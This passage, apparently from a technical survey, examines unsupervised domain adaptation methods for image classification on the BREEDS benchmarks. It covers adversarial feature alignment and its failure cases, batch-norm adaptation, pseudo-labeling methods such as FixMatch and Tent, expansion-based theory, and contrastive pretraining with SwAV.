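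Ganin and colleagues tested DANN in a small demonstration. The source data formed two interlocking crescents of 150 points each, one per label, and the target was data of the same kind rotated by 35 degrees. A standard network misclassified part of the target, while DANN classified all of it correctly. The rotation was the same for both labels.

### The bound behind the method

DANN's justification is the bound on target error from the background section, which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove for any classifier *f* from a permitted class. Write $\varepsilon_S(f)$ and $\varepsilon_T(f)$ for its error on source and target. Then

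$$\varepsilon_T(f)\le\varepsilon_S(f)+\tfrac12\,d(S,T)+\lambda,$$

where

$$d(S,T)=2\sup_{f,f'}\Big|P_S[f(x)\neq f'(x)]-P_T[f(x)\neq f'(x)]\Big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{f}\big[\varepsilon_S(f)+\varepsilon_T(f)\big].$$

The divergence *d* measures how much two permitted classifiers' rate of disagreement can differ between the two domains, and λ is again the lowest combined error of any single classifier. When *d* is estimated from samples, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.

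To prove the bound, let $f^*$ be the classifier that achieves λ. If *f* is wrong on a target image, either $f^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. By the definition of *d*, they disagree on the target at most ½*d* more often than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(f)+\varepsilon_S(f^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

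Computing a divergence of this kind exactly is hard, so Ganin and colleagues describe an approximation. They train a classifier to tell source from target and estimate the distance as 2(1 − 2*e*), where *e* is the classifier's error. The distance is 2 when the classifier is always right and 0 when it does no better than chance. In DANN, the domain classifier serves this purpose during training, and the encoder's updates reduce the distance.

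DANN reduces the source error and an estimate of the divergence, but it does not try to reduce λ, because computing λ requires target labels. For BREEDS, λ is probably small when the classifier takes the original images as input. When the classifier takes features instead, λ depends on the encoder, and training the encoder can increase it, so the usual assumption that λ is small and stays small can fail.

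### A perfect match with every label wrong

Suppose the source has equal numbers of poodles, labeled "dog", and tabby cats, labeled "cat". The target has equal numbers of terriers and Siamese cats, without labels. The encoder maps every image to a single number, as follows:

| | Feature −1 | Feature +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | tabby cats | poodles |
| Target | terriers | Siamese cats |

The last layer learns to predict "dog" at +1 and "cat" at −1, so its source error is 0. Half the images in each domain are at −1 and half at +1, so the domain classifier does no better than chance, and the divergence is 0. But the last layer labels every terrier a cat and every Siamese cat a dog, so its target error is 1.

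The bound still holds because λ has risen to 1. Any classifier on these features must give the same answer for every animal at −1, where the source animals are cats and the target animals are dogs, so it is right about one domain and wrong about the other. The same is true at +1. Its source and target errors therefore add up to 1, and the bound is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.

An encoder that put the terriers at +1 and the Siamese cats at −1 would have zero target error and the same value of *E*, so the objective cannot distinguish the best encoder from the worst. With more superclasses, more wrong alignments are possible. If each of Living-17's superclasses formed one cluster of equal size, there would be 17!, or about 356 trillion, ways to align the target clusters perfectly with the source clusters, and only one would be correct.

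Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give a continuous version in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Their source is spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 to the right of −½. Their target is spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 to the left of 3/2. A classifier that answers 1 only between −½ and 3/2 is perfect on both. If the encoder adds 1 to every source point and subtracts 1 from every target point, both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, but their labels are opposite everywhere. Any classifier's source and target errors then again sum to 1, so lowering the source error raises the target error by the same amount.

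Before encoding, no input occurs in both domains, so covariate shift holds trivially, as it does in BREEDS. After encoding, the domains share every feature value but disagree on every label. Zhao and colleagues conclude that alignment can destroy a favorable relation between the domains. They also prove a bound in which the distance between the two labeling rules replaces λ. The bound makes explicit that, besides low source error and matching features, each feature value must have the same label in both domains.

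Their better-known result shows that if class proportions differ between source and target, any encoder that matches the features perfectly must have a substantial combined error, because the classifier then predicts each class equally often in both domains. In the domain generalization setting, *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) describes the same trade-off between alignment and training loss, and proposes aligning the domains separately within subgroups of the data. Zhao and colleagues' lower bound is close to zero on the original BREEDS tasks, where the class proportions hardly change. They point out that it is also zero on their own example of swapped classes, where the combined error is 1.

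In their experiments on handwritten and house-number digits, DANN's target accuracy rose steeply in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while its accuracy on the source training data kept rising. They attribute the decline to differing class proportions. A user with only source labels would not see this decline, and so would not know when to stop training.

Real encoders are more constrained than the one in the table. Terriers and poodles share muzzles, ears and curly coats, so a network that already separates poodles from cats would have to change a good deal to group terriers with cats. This resistance comes from the network and depends on how good its starting point is. A standard network on Living-17 already puts many target images in the wrong superclass, and alignment can match the features by pulling those images further into the wrong cluster.

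Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, discuss a milder case. In one of their tasks, the source has photographs of landbirds on land and on water, but of waterbirds only on land. They argue that adversarial alignment can match the missing group, waterbirds on water, to one of the source groups, a failure known as "collapse". Their own method assumes that each combination of bird and background looks the same in both domains. The target's water photographs are then a mixture of a known group, the landbirds, and the unseen waterbirds, whose share the method can estimate. Living-17 has no such known group, because every target subclass is new.

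### Images that augmentation cannot reach

Training normally uses augmented images, such as crops and recolored copies, and these link some target images to source labels. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) analyzes how far this helps. The proof of its Proposition 3 uses eight images in four pairs, each with one image from each of two classes. Pair A is the labeled source, and pairs B, C and D are the target. The pairs form a ring in the order A, B, C, D. Augmentation can turn an image into its partner or into an image from a neighboring pair, and a move to a neighboring pair is more likely to keep the class than to change it.

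Augmented copies of A therefore land in A, B and D, but never in C. Standard training on those copies gets the labels in B and D right, since most copies that land on each image carry its true class. The loss never involves C, so a classifier that minimizes it can give the two images in C any labels. If both labels are wrong, the error on the six target images is one third.

DANN's extra term doesn't help. An encoder could map the class-1 images of A, B and D and the class-2 image of C to one feature vector, and the other four images to a second. Each vector would then have half of the source images and half of the target images, so the domain classifier could do no better than predict the overall mix of one quarter source and three quarters target. Alignment would be perfect and the source loss as low as it can be, but the two images in C would still be assigned to each other's classes.

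According to the proposition, some optimal solutions are of this kind. Others label C correctly, and the proposition does not establish which kind gradient descent would find. Its worst case is also milder than the cat and dog example, because augmentation determines the labels of B and D. Under a further condition on the augmentation, contrastive pretraining solves the same eight-image problem completely, because it also uses the links between B, C and D.

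In Living-17, recoloring or lightly cropping a photo of a gibbon will not produce a whole gorilla, but a very small crop might show only a patch of dark fur that could belong to either. How much of a target superclass can be reached therefore depends on the augmentations, and the proposition gives no estimate for real photographs.

### What the variants change

Several later methods also use alignment but change what has to match. Long, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, observed that plain alignment may miss the separate clusters that classes form. In their method, often called conditional DANN, the domain classifier receives the feature vector combined with the last layer's predicted probabilities. In effect, this aligns the features of source images predicted to be dogs with those of target images predicted to be dogs. The method also accounts for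 how uncertain the predictions are.

The target has no labels, so conditioning relies on the network's predictions, which can be wrong. In the swapped example, the network predicts "cat" for both tabby cats and terriers, and both have the feature value −1, so the conditional domain classifier cannot tell them apart. More generally, because the prediction is a function of the features, if the features match perfectly, the pairs of feature and prediction match too. Conditioning can influence training before the features match, but it cannot rule out a wrong match.

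Other class-aware methods face the same difficulty. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Regularized Conditional Alignment* (2019) trains one predictor for class and domain jointly, and trains the encoder to make the domains indistinguishable within each class. *Cycle-consistent Conditional Adversarial Transfer Networks* (2019) claims to penalize the errors that wrong predictions introduce into conditional DANN. As *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) notes, a line of class-wise methods assumes that the distribution of features given the label is stable across domains. Images of gibbons and gorillas are distributed differently, so the encoder has to make their features match, and training it to do this requires knowing which target images are apes.

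*Maximum classifier discrepancy*, one of the alignment methods that Garg and colleagues ran on all four BREEDS tasks, doesn't use a domain classifier. It trains two last layers on the same encoder, alternating between two steps. The first step fixes the encoder and trains both layers to disagree as much as possible on target images while remaining accurate on the source. The second fixes the layers and trains the encoder to reduce the disagreement. This closely follows the definition of *d*, because two classifiers that are accurate on the source rarely disagree there, so *d* is mostly their disagreement on the target. The method should help with a gorilla that lies where the source data leave the boundary undecided. It has no effect on a gorilla deep inside the bear cluster, because both layers classify it as a bear, or in the swapped example, where the two layers agree on every image.

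### Matching only means and variances

Simpler methods adjust a trained network without retraining its encoder. CORAL matches the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the features, where the covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. One form moves each target feature vector *z* to

$$\tilde z=\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t^{-1/2}(z-\mu_t)+\mu_s,$$

with *s* for source and *t* for target. *Batch-norm adaptation* applies the same idea inside the network. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each channel of activations using a mean and variance recorded during training. Adaptation replaces the recorded values with ones computed on the target images.

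Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, tested batch-norm adaptation on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Its accuracy in percent was:

| Test set | What differs from training | Original network | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | nothing | 76.1 | 75.6 |
| ImageNet-C | noise, blur, weather and digital effects | 38.1 | 46.9 |
| Stylized ImageNet | texture and style | 7.1 | 10.2 |
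| ImageNetV2 | a new collection of photographs | 63.2 | 60.9 |

Adaptation helps when blur or noise changes the local statistics of the images, but not when the new images are ordinary photographs. The small losses on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 occur because training used augmented images and the adaptation did not. Burns and Steinhardt prevented these losses by augmenting the images while recomputing the statistics. With this change, adaptation neither hurt nor clearly helped on ImageNetV2. BREEDS is similar to ImageNetV2 in this respect because its target images are also ordinary photographs.

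They also describe a failure that is directly relevant to superclasses. Suppose the features of one class form two clusters, centered at −9 and −1, each with variance 1 and half of the images, and a classifier assigns negative numbers to this class. In the target, the cluster at −9 grows to three quarters of the images, while both clusters keep their centers and variances. This lowers the class mean from −5 to −7 and the class variance from 17 to 13. Restoring the old mean and variance moves the center of the other cluster from −1 to about +1.9, across the boundary, and the classifier's error on this class rises from about 4% to about 24%.

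The "mammal" superclass in Entity-13 is a real mixture of this kind, with twice as many dog subclasses in the target as in the source. A correction that restores the source mean would remove the effect of the extra dogs as if it were a distortion. In most of BREEDS the clusters are also replaced, not just resized, so the change in the mean reflects the new subclasses.

The effect of adaptation also depends on the depth of the layer. When Burns and Steinhardt adapted a network to a target containing only some of the classes, accuracy fell, in the worst case to below 50%. Leaving the last 16 of the 37 batch normalization layers unadapted prevented most of the loss, while leaving the first layers unadapted did not. Early layers respond to edges and colors, which are much the same for every class, and late layers respond to the classes themselves. On BREEDS, adapting the early layers corrects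 little, because both domains are photographs from ImageNet. The source and target features differ mostly in the late layers, where adaptation is riskiest.

### What is left to match

When photographs become sketches, every class loses color and texture, so an encoder that ignores them aligns all the classes at once. BREEDS splits subclasses between source and target at random, so the target animals share no distinguishing trait except by chance. The differences between gorillas and gibbons have little to do with those between papillons and Pekinese. A domain classifier can still tell source from target by learning which animals belong to each, but the encoder then has to remove different distinguishing features for each superclass.

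Removing those differences is fine in itself, since Living-17 doesn't require a classifier to tell gorillas from gibbons. But the domain label only marks gorillas as new, and doesn't indicate whether their features should move toward those of gibbons or bears.

Shen and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish augmented source and target images of the same class. The average error was 36.6% on Living-17 and 27.4% on DomainNet, where guessing would give 50%. Distinguishing two classes within the same domain gave errors of 21.4% and 32.9%, respectively. Classes were therefore easier to distinguish than domains in Living-17, but harder in DomainNet. Each classifier had few training images, which probably inflates all four errors.

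They ran the same-class test on features from DANN with strong augmentation. The error was 18.0% on Living-17 and 13.6% on DomainNet, whereas a perfect match, as in the swapped example, would give 50%. On the distance scale that Ganin and colleagues use, 18.0% corresponds to 1.28 out of a possible 2. These errors are not comparable with the ones measured on pixels, because the encoder had trained on all the classes. Source and target apes thus remain easy to tell apart after alignment. DANN still had higher target accuracy than standard training on Living-17, so its gain there cannot have come from making the two domains indistinguishable.

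## Pseudo-labeling: training on the model's own predictions

*Self-training* starts by guessing what the target images show, which plain feature alignment does not do. A network trained on gibbons and orangutans already labels many gorilla photographs "ape", and self-training treats these predictions, called *pseudo-labels*, as if they were true labels.

### From plain pseudo-labels to FixMatch

In the plain version, a classifier $f_0$ learns from the labeled source images. It then gives each unlabeled target image $x'_j$ the pseudo-label $\hat y_j$, which is the superclass it considers most probable. A new classifier *f* then learns to minimize

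$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(f(x'_j),\hat y_j).$$

If *f* fits every pseudo-label, it repeats every mistake that $f_0$ made, so it can improve on $f_0$ only where it fails to fit a pseudo-label. *f* is less likely to fit the wrong pseudo-labels if it must also satisfy *consistency*, meaning that its prediction stays the same when an image changes slightly.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, tested pseudo-labeling on six pairs of datasets, mostly digits and traffic signs. Pseudo-labeling alone improved on standard training by 2.5 to 7.9 points, and adding a consistency penalty raised accuracy further on all six. When the source was handwritten digits and the target was the same digits on colored backgrounds, accuracy was 57.3% with standard training, 60.7% with pseudo-labels, and 79.8% with pseudo-labels and the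 consistency penalty. These figures are optimistic because they are the best accuracies reached on labeled target data during training.

*FixMatch* (2020) combines pseudo-labels and consistency in every training step:

1. The program computes the standard loss on a batch of labeled source images.
2. It makes a weakly altered copy α(x′) of each unlabeled target image, for example by flipping or slightly shifting it, and the network predicts a superclass for the copy.
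3. If the network's highest probability is at least a threshold τ, usually 0.95, the prediction becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise the image contributes nothing to this step.
4. The program makes a strongly altered copy 𝒜(x′) of the same image, with distorted colors or a blanked-out patch, and trains the network to predict the pseudo-label for that copy.

With *n* source and *m* target images in the batch, the loss is

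$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(\alpha(x_i)),y_i)+\omega\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\Big[\max_k f(\alpha(x'_j))_k\ge\tau\Big]\,\ell\big(f(\mathcal A(x'_j)),\hat y_j\big),$$

where ω is the weight of the target images and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the network labels a clear photograph of a gorilla "ape" with 97% confidence. Step 4 might crop and darken the photograph until little more than black fur remains, and train the network to label that "ape" too. The network then becomes more likely to label other gorilla photographs that show mostly fur "ape", and some of them pass the threshold in later steps. But if the network is 97% confident that the first gorilla is a bear, the same procedure makes it more likely to label the other gorillas "bear".

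The threshold should keep out most wrong pseudo-labels, but it works less well on new subclasses, where Su and colleagues found that a network still makes many of its wrong predictions with high confidence.

### Noisy Student and SENTRY

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, trained a "teacher" network on labeled images and used it to pseudo-label 300 million others. They then trained a "student" of equal or larger size on both sets, adding random noise to the network and strongly augmenting the images so that the student would generalize better than the teacher. The student then became the teacher for the next round.

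The method reached 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet and raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, from 61.0% to 83.7%. Its teacher had labeled examples of every class it had to recognize, whereas a BREEDS teacher has no labeled examples of the target subclasses.

*SENTRY* (2020) replaces the confidence threshold with a vote. The network predicts a superclass for several randomly altered copies of a target image. Training raises the network's confidence when these predictions agree and lowers it when they disagree. In the paper's tests, agreement identified correct predictions, and disagreement identified wrong ones, with 75–80% precision.

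Lowering the network's confidence is useful because it resembles training with the true label. With two labels, if the network gives the wrong one a probability above one half, both kinds of training push that probability down. The larger risk is that the network gives the same wrong answer for every copy of an image, such as labeling a gorilla a bear each time, and SENTRY reinforces it. At 75–80% precision, one in every four or five predictions that SENTRY reinforces is wrong.

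### Tent: adapting while testing

Tent, short for "test entropy", needs neither source images nor a second round of training. *Tent* (2020) takes a trained network and a batch of unlabeled test images, and adjusts the network to reduce the average *entropy* of its predictions,

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of superclass *k*. Entropy is high when the network is unsure and zero when it gives one superclass a probability of 1. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains, the only parameters that change are the scale and shift that each batch normalization layer applies to its channels.

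If the network assigns a gorilla image a 60% probability of "bear" and 40% of "ape", the entropy is 0.67, and at 90% "bear" it would be 0.33. Minimizing entropy on this image alone pushes the prediction toward "bear". But all the images share the same few parameters, so if the predictions for most gorillas in the batch lean toward "ape", the update may move this one toward "ape" too. Entropy minimization is therefore close to pseudo-labeling with labels that change at every step, and Wei and colleagues note that the two are equivalent in some settings.

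Entropy minimization can also fail easily, because a network can reach zero entropy by labeling every image a dog with complete confidence. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that errors can accumulate during adaptation. In one of Wei and colleagues' experiments, entropy minimization with a consistency penalty but no pseudo-labels did worse than standard training on five of the six dataset pairs. On the colored digits, it reached 28.9%, compared with 57.3% for standard training. That experiment updated the whole network, so Tent's narrower updates may be safer.

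Researchers mostly test Tent on damaged images. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) still uses it as a baseline on photographs with added noise, blur and similar corruptions. Like batch-norm adaptation, Tent adjusts the normalization layers, which suits such damage better than new subclasses because the difference between a gorilla and a gibbon is not a simple scaling and shifting of features.

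### The expansion assumption

Self-training can correct mistakes only if wrongly labeled images have enough correctly labeled neighbors. Wei and colleagues make this precise. Let B(x) be the set of images that an allowed augmentation and a further tiny change can produce from *x*. Two images are neighbors if their sets overlap, and the neighborhood N(V) of a set of images *V* contains every neighbor of every image in *V*. Let $P_i$ be the distribution of images in class *i*. The class satisfies *(a, c)-expansion* if

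$$P_i(N(V))\ge\min\{c\,P_i(V),1\}\quad\text{for every set } V \text{ with } P_i(V)\le a.$$

This means that every small group of images in the class has a neighborhood at least *c* times its own size. A class made of two unconnected clusters fails this condition if either cluster is small enough to count as *V*, because that cluster has no neighbors outside itself.

They also assume that classes rarely touch. The true labeling may change under an allowed alteration for at most a small fraction μ of images. Their classifier minimizes a weighted sum of its disagreement with the pseudo-labels and its inconsistency between neighbors. If the initial classifier $f_0$ mislabels less than a third of every class, and expansion holds with *c* above 3, the final error satisfies

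$$\mathrm{err}(f)\le\frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{err}(f_0)+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

The proof is easiest to follow when *f* is perfectly consistent. Let *V* be the images that both $f_0$ and *f* get wrong. The neighbors of *V* in the same class get the same wrong labels from *f*. If *V* is larger than $\mathrm{err}(f_0)/(c-1)$, expansion makes its neighborhood larger than the size of *V* plus the size of the set of all $f_0$'s mistakes. So the set of images that *f* gets wrong and $f_0$ gets right must be larger than *V*, and *f* disagrees with the pseudo-labels on each of them. These disagreements add more to the loss than *f* saves by agreeing with the wrong pseudo-labels on *V*, so the true labeling would have a lower loss.

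In the theorem, *c* can be no larger than one over the worst class's initial error. If every class starts with a 20% error, *c* can be at most 5, and the bound is then 10% plus 2.5μ. If every class starts at 10%, the bound falls to 2.2% plus about 2.2μ. When the initial error is near one third, the theorem guarantees no improvement. On the four BREEDS tasks, the ResNet-50s that Santurkar and colleagues trained misclassified between 37.5% and 58.2% of target images, so at least one superclass in each task had an error above one third.

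Wei and colleagues checked expansion on images from a generative network, covering ten superclasses such as dog, bird and boat. Their classifier misclassified 6.3% of the images, and at least 20% of the images had a nearly identical neighbor that it misclassified. Self-training raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95.7% and corrected about two thirds of the misclassified neighbors, most often those closest to the original image. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it does not test whether expansion extends from one subclass to another, because the same subclasses appeared in training and testing.

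### Linking new subclasses to old ones

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, replaced the assumption that each class expands as a whole. They divide the data into components, each with a source part $S_i$ and a target part $T_i$ that share a label. Their example has poodles eating dog food in the source and Labradors eating meat in the target. They assume that:

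- on each $S_i$, the teacher predicts the correct label more often than any other label, by a margin of at least γ;
- no component is more than *r* times as common in the target as in the source;
- every subset of $S_i\cup T_i$ with at most half of its probability has a neighborhood at least *c* times as large, where *c* is above 1 and source and target parts count equally.

Their algorithm looks for the classifier *g* that agrees with the teacher on as many source images as possible, among classifiers that are inconsistent on at most a fraction μ of all images. The target error then satisfies

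$$\varepsilon_T(g)\le 24\,\frac{r\mu}{\gamma}$$

when *c* is 2 or more. For smaller *c*, the factor 24 becomes 8(*c* + 1)/(*c* − 1), which grows without limit as *c* approaches 1.

The teacher's accuracy on the target doesn't appear in the bound, so the bound can hold even if the teacher is wrong about every gorilla. Expansion and consistency together force *g* to give nearly all of a component the same label. Agreement with the teacher on the source part makes this the right label for most components, and the target part gets the same label because it belongs to the same component. The proof allows *g* to mislabel some components entirely, but it limits their total size.

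With *c* = 2, *r* = 1 and γ = 0.5, the bound is 4.8% if μ is 0.1% and 48% if μ is 1%. The guarantee is therefore useful only when augmentation almost never turns an image of an ape into one of a bear.

Expansion is also a strong requirement for unseen subclasses. $S_i$ has exactly half of the component's probability, so its neighborhood must extend into $T_i$. For *c* up to 2, at least a fraction *c* − 1 of the target part must have a neighbor in the source part. With *c* = 1.5, at least half of the gorilla photographs would need to be one step of augmentation away from a photograph of, say, a gibbon.

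Shen and colleagues give some indirect evidence about this on Living-17. Their classifiers confused augmented source and target images 36.6% of the time when the images shared a superclass and 19.6% of the time when they didn't. Source apes, for example, therefore overlap more with target apes than with other target animals. The theory needs this pattern, but the measurement doesn't show that the overlap is large enough.

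### Self-training on the BREEDS tasks

Cai and colleagues tested FixMatch on a random version of Entity-30 with 157,487 labeled source images and 150,341 unlabeled target images. Because they expected little overlap between the pixels of different subclasses, they started from a ResNet-50 encoder pretrained on unlabeled ImageNet images, including images of the target subclasses. Fine-tuning it on the source for 30 epochs gave a target accuracy of 56.7%. Another 30 epochs with FixMatch raised this to 72.6%, averaged over three runs, while source accuracy fell from 91.9% to 90.9%. FixMatch also beat the two alignment methods in the experiment.

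About a quarter of the gain came from distribution alignment, which pushes the predicted superclass proportions toward those of the labeled data. Without it, target accuracy was 68.5%. Distribution alignment suits BREEDS because the source and target have nearly the same proportions of each superclass. In *RLSbench*, Garg and colleagues changed those proportions and found that popular adaptation methods, including self-training, often did worse than standard training when the change was severe. Resampling target images to balance their pseudo-labels, then reweighting the final classifier, often recovered 2 to 10 points.

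Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift*, trained networks from random weights to separate the effect of self-training from that of a pretrained encoder. They also used strong augmentation for the standard baseline and chose hyperparameters by accuracy on held-out source data. The last column below is the fraction of the baseline's errors that FixMatch removed.

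| Task | Standard training, target accuracy | FixMatch, target accuracy | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 68.3 | 77.9 | 30% |
| Living-17 | 60.3 | 71.3 | 28% |
| Entity-30 | 55.8 | 66.4 | 24% |
| Nonliving-26 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 21% |

FixMatch gained 10 to 11 points on every task without pretraining or target labels. These gains are well beyond what Wei and colleagues' theorem can explain, given how many mistakes the networks make at the start.

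### A majority vote in each subclass

A constructed example shows how consistency can turn a modest starting accuracy into complete success or failure. Suppose a target superclass contains equal numbers of gorillas and chimpanzees, and every wrong pseudo-label is "bear". Augmentation links all gorillas to one another and all chimpanzees to one another, but it doesn't link the two groups to each other or to any source image.

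A perfectly consistent classifier must give all gorillas the same label. If 70% of their pseudo-labels are "ape" and 30% are "bear", predicting "ape" contradicts fewer pseudo-labels, so the classifier learns to predict "ape". In the same way, it gives every subclass its majority pseudo-label.

| | Gorillas labeled correctly | Chimpanzees labeled correctly | Accuracy on apes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, before | 70% | 55% | 62.5% |
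| Case A, after | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Case B, before | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Case B, after | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The starting accuracies for chimpanzees differ by only 15 points, but the final accuracies for apes differ by 50. In case B, self-training makes the classifier worse even though most of its pseudo-labels for apes are correct. From this example, we would expect self-training to make the classifier label a whole subclass correctly or incorrectly, depending on its initial accuracy on that subclass.

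Real training differs from the example in several ways. If the wrong pseudo-labels are spread over several superclasses, 40% accuracy can be enough. With 40% "ape", 35% "bear" and 25% "monkey", the model ends up labeling all the chimpanzees "ape". FixMatch also uses only confident predictions as pseudo-labels. Suppose half of the correct predictions pass the threshold but only a quarter of the wrong ones do. Then, out of 100 chimpanzees, 20 are pseudo-labeled "ape" and 15 are pseudo-labeled incorrectly, so "ape" is the most common label at 40% accuracy even if all the wrong predictions are the same superclass.

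Links between target and source subclasses matter most. Suppose augmentation connects the chimpanzees to an equally large group of gibbons with true labels. The combined group then has 70% correct labels, so the whole group ends up labeled "ape". Initial accuracy on the target is therefore decisive for subclasses with no links to the right source subclass, while Cai and colleagues' theorem covers subclasses that have them. Isolated subclasses need better initial predictions, and linked ones need augmentations or features that strengthen the link.

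### Does self-training win and lose whole subclasses?

The BREEDS accuracies above are averages over all target subclasses, so they can't show whether pseudo-labeling gets whole subclasses right or wrong. If it did, FixMatch's 71.3% on Living-17 would mean that it got about 24 of the 34 subclasses right, but a similar improvement on every subclass would give the same average. The table from Garg and colleagues fits the weaker idea that a more accurate starting model helps, because the fraction of errors removed rises with the baseline's accuracy. But that pattern comes from only four tasks, which also differ in their labels and numbers of subclasses.

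Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021) provide the closest direct evidence in *The Rich Get Richer*. They tracked a network's accuracy on each class of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, as it learned from a few labeled images and many unlabeled ones. With 25 labels per class, accuracy on "automobile" started high and kept improving, while accuracy on "dog" started low and stayed low. When they cut the labels for five of the classes to 12 each, accuracy on dogs fell during training. In their explanation, as in the majority example, the altered copies of a wrongly labeled image come to agree on the wrong class. The experiment had no domain shift, though, and its groups were whole classes, not subclasses that share a label.

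Garg and colleagues reach a related conclusion in a mathematical model of domain shift, where one feature predicts the label in both domains and another predicts it only in the source. Self-training can find the best target classifier if it starts from a good enough one, but it can fail if it starts from a classifier produced by standard training. The good starting classifier comes from contrastive pretraining, which also changes the features, so the two cases differ in more than initial accuracy.

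Other results fit the prediction less well. *AffordAny* (2026) applied one cautious round of self-training to a different task, locating the part of a 3D object that a person would use for a given action. Performance improved on 49 of 71 unseen object categories. The average gain was larger for categories with at most 50 training samples than for common ones, although fewer than half of these rare categories improved. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) reports that its method substantially improves predictions on images that the original network misclassified. However, the method also learns features, and its tests use corrupted images, where mistakes can come from the corruption rather than from an unfamiliar kind of object.

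Every target image in BREEDS still has its original ImageNet class, so a researcher could test this directly by comparing accuracy on each target subclass before and after self-training. If the majority example is right, subclasses should move toward 0% or 100%, and subclasses that start low should lose accuracy unless their features are close to the features of a source subclass with the same label. Living-17 has only 50 test images per subclass, but that is enough to tell a subclass near 0% from one near 70%.

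## Contrastive pretraining on unlabeled source and target images

Self-training can reinforce a network's early mistakes because it starts with a classifier trained only on gibbons and orangutans. Contrastive pretraining first trains the encoder on unlabeled images, including gorillas and chimpanzees, and then uses the source labels.

### The procedure

Shen and colleagues adapt a network in two steps:

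1. Pool the source and target training images and ignore the labels. Train the encoder *h* so that two augmented copies of one image get similar feature vectors, while copies of different images get dissimilar ones.
2. Add a last layer with random weights and train on the labeled source images with the standard loss.

Neither step pushes source and target features together, as DANN does, and neither assigns a label to a target image.

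There are many versions of the loss in the first step. For their theory, Shen and colleagues use the *spectral contrastive loss*. Let *x* and *x*⁺ be two augmented copies of one image, called a *positive pair*, and let *x* and *x*′ be copies of two images drawn independently. The loss is

$$L(h)=-2\,\mathbb E\big[h(x)\cdot h(x^+)\big]+\mathbb E\big[(h(x)\cdot h(x'))^2\big].$$

The first term falls when the feature vectors of a positive pair point the same way. The second grows when the vectors of unrelated images overlap, so the encoder cannot lower the loss by giving every image the same vector. Two different photographs of gorillas count as unrelated, so the second term pushes their vectors apart. The vectors end up close together only if augmentation links the two photographs.

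### SwAV

For the BREEDS tasks, Shen and colleagues pretrained with SwAV, which Caron, Misra and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments*. SwAV compares each image with *K* learned vectors, called *prototypes*, instead of comparing images with one another. The name is short for "swapping assignments between views". For two copies of an image with feature vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$ of length 1, one training step goes as follows:

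1. Compute each copy's similarity to every prototype $c_k$ and turn the similarities into probabilities, $p^{(k)}=\exp(z\cdot c_k/\nu)\big/\sum_j\exp(z\cdot c_j/\nu)$, where ν is a fixed constant.
2. Compute a *code* *q* for each copy, which says how strongly it belongs to each prototype. The codes maximize the total similarity between the images in the batch and their prototypes, on the condition that every prototype receives an equal share of the batch.
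3. Predict the code of each copy from the features of the other, by minimizing

$$-\sum_k q_2^{(k)}\log p_1^{(k)}-\sum_k q_1^{(k)}\log p_2^{(k)}.$$

The equal shares serve the same purpose as the second term in the spectral loss. Without them, the network could assign every image to the same prototype and predict all the codes perfectly.

SwAV also uses more than two copies of each image. Its *multi-crop* method takes two large crops and several small, low-resolution ones. Only the large crops get codes, and the network has to predict them from the small crops as well. If a small crop shows part of a gorilla's arm, the network learns to give it the code of the whole animal. When the same crop could have come from a chimpanzee, the two animals' features tend to move together.

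Shen and colleagues used ten SwAV prototypes per superclass. On Living-17, this gives 170 prototypes for the 68 source and target subclasses, or 2.5 per subclass. They chose SwAV's hyperparameters using the pretraining loss, without any labels. After 400 epochs of pretraining on Living-17, they trained the whole network on the source labels for 100 epochs, with the encoder's learning rate set to a tenth of the last layer's. On Entity-30, which is much larger, they froze the encoder and trained only the last layer.

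### Images as nodes in a graph

Shen and colleagues use a graph to explain why a last layer fitted to gibbons can work on gorillas even though nothing forced their features to match. The approach follows a 2021 analysis of contrastive learning by HaoChen and others. Every possible augmented image is a node, and the weight of the edge between two images is the probability that they form a positive pair, which happens when augmentation produces both from one original. A crop may keep as little as 8% of the picture, so a small patch of fur can link photographs of quite different animals.

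Suppose that there are *N* equally likely images. Let *A* be the *N* × *N* table of edge weights, and let *F* be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors. The spectral loss then equals

$$\Big\|N A-\tfrac1N FF^{\top}\Big\|^2+\text{constant},$$

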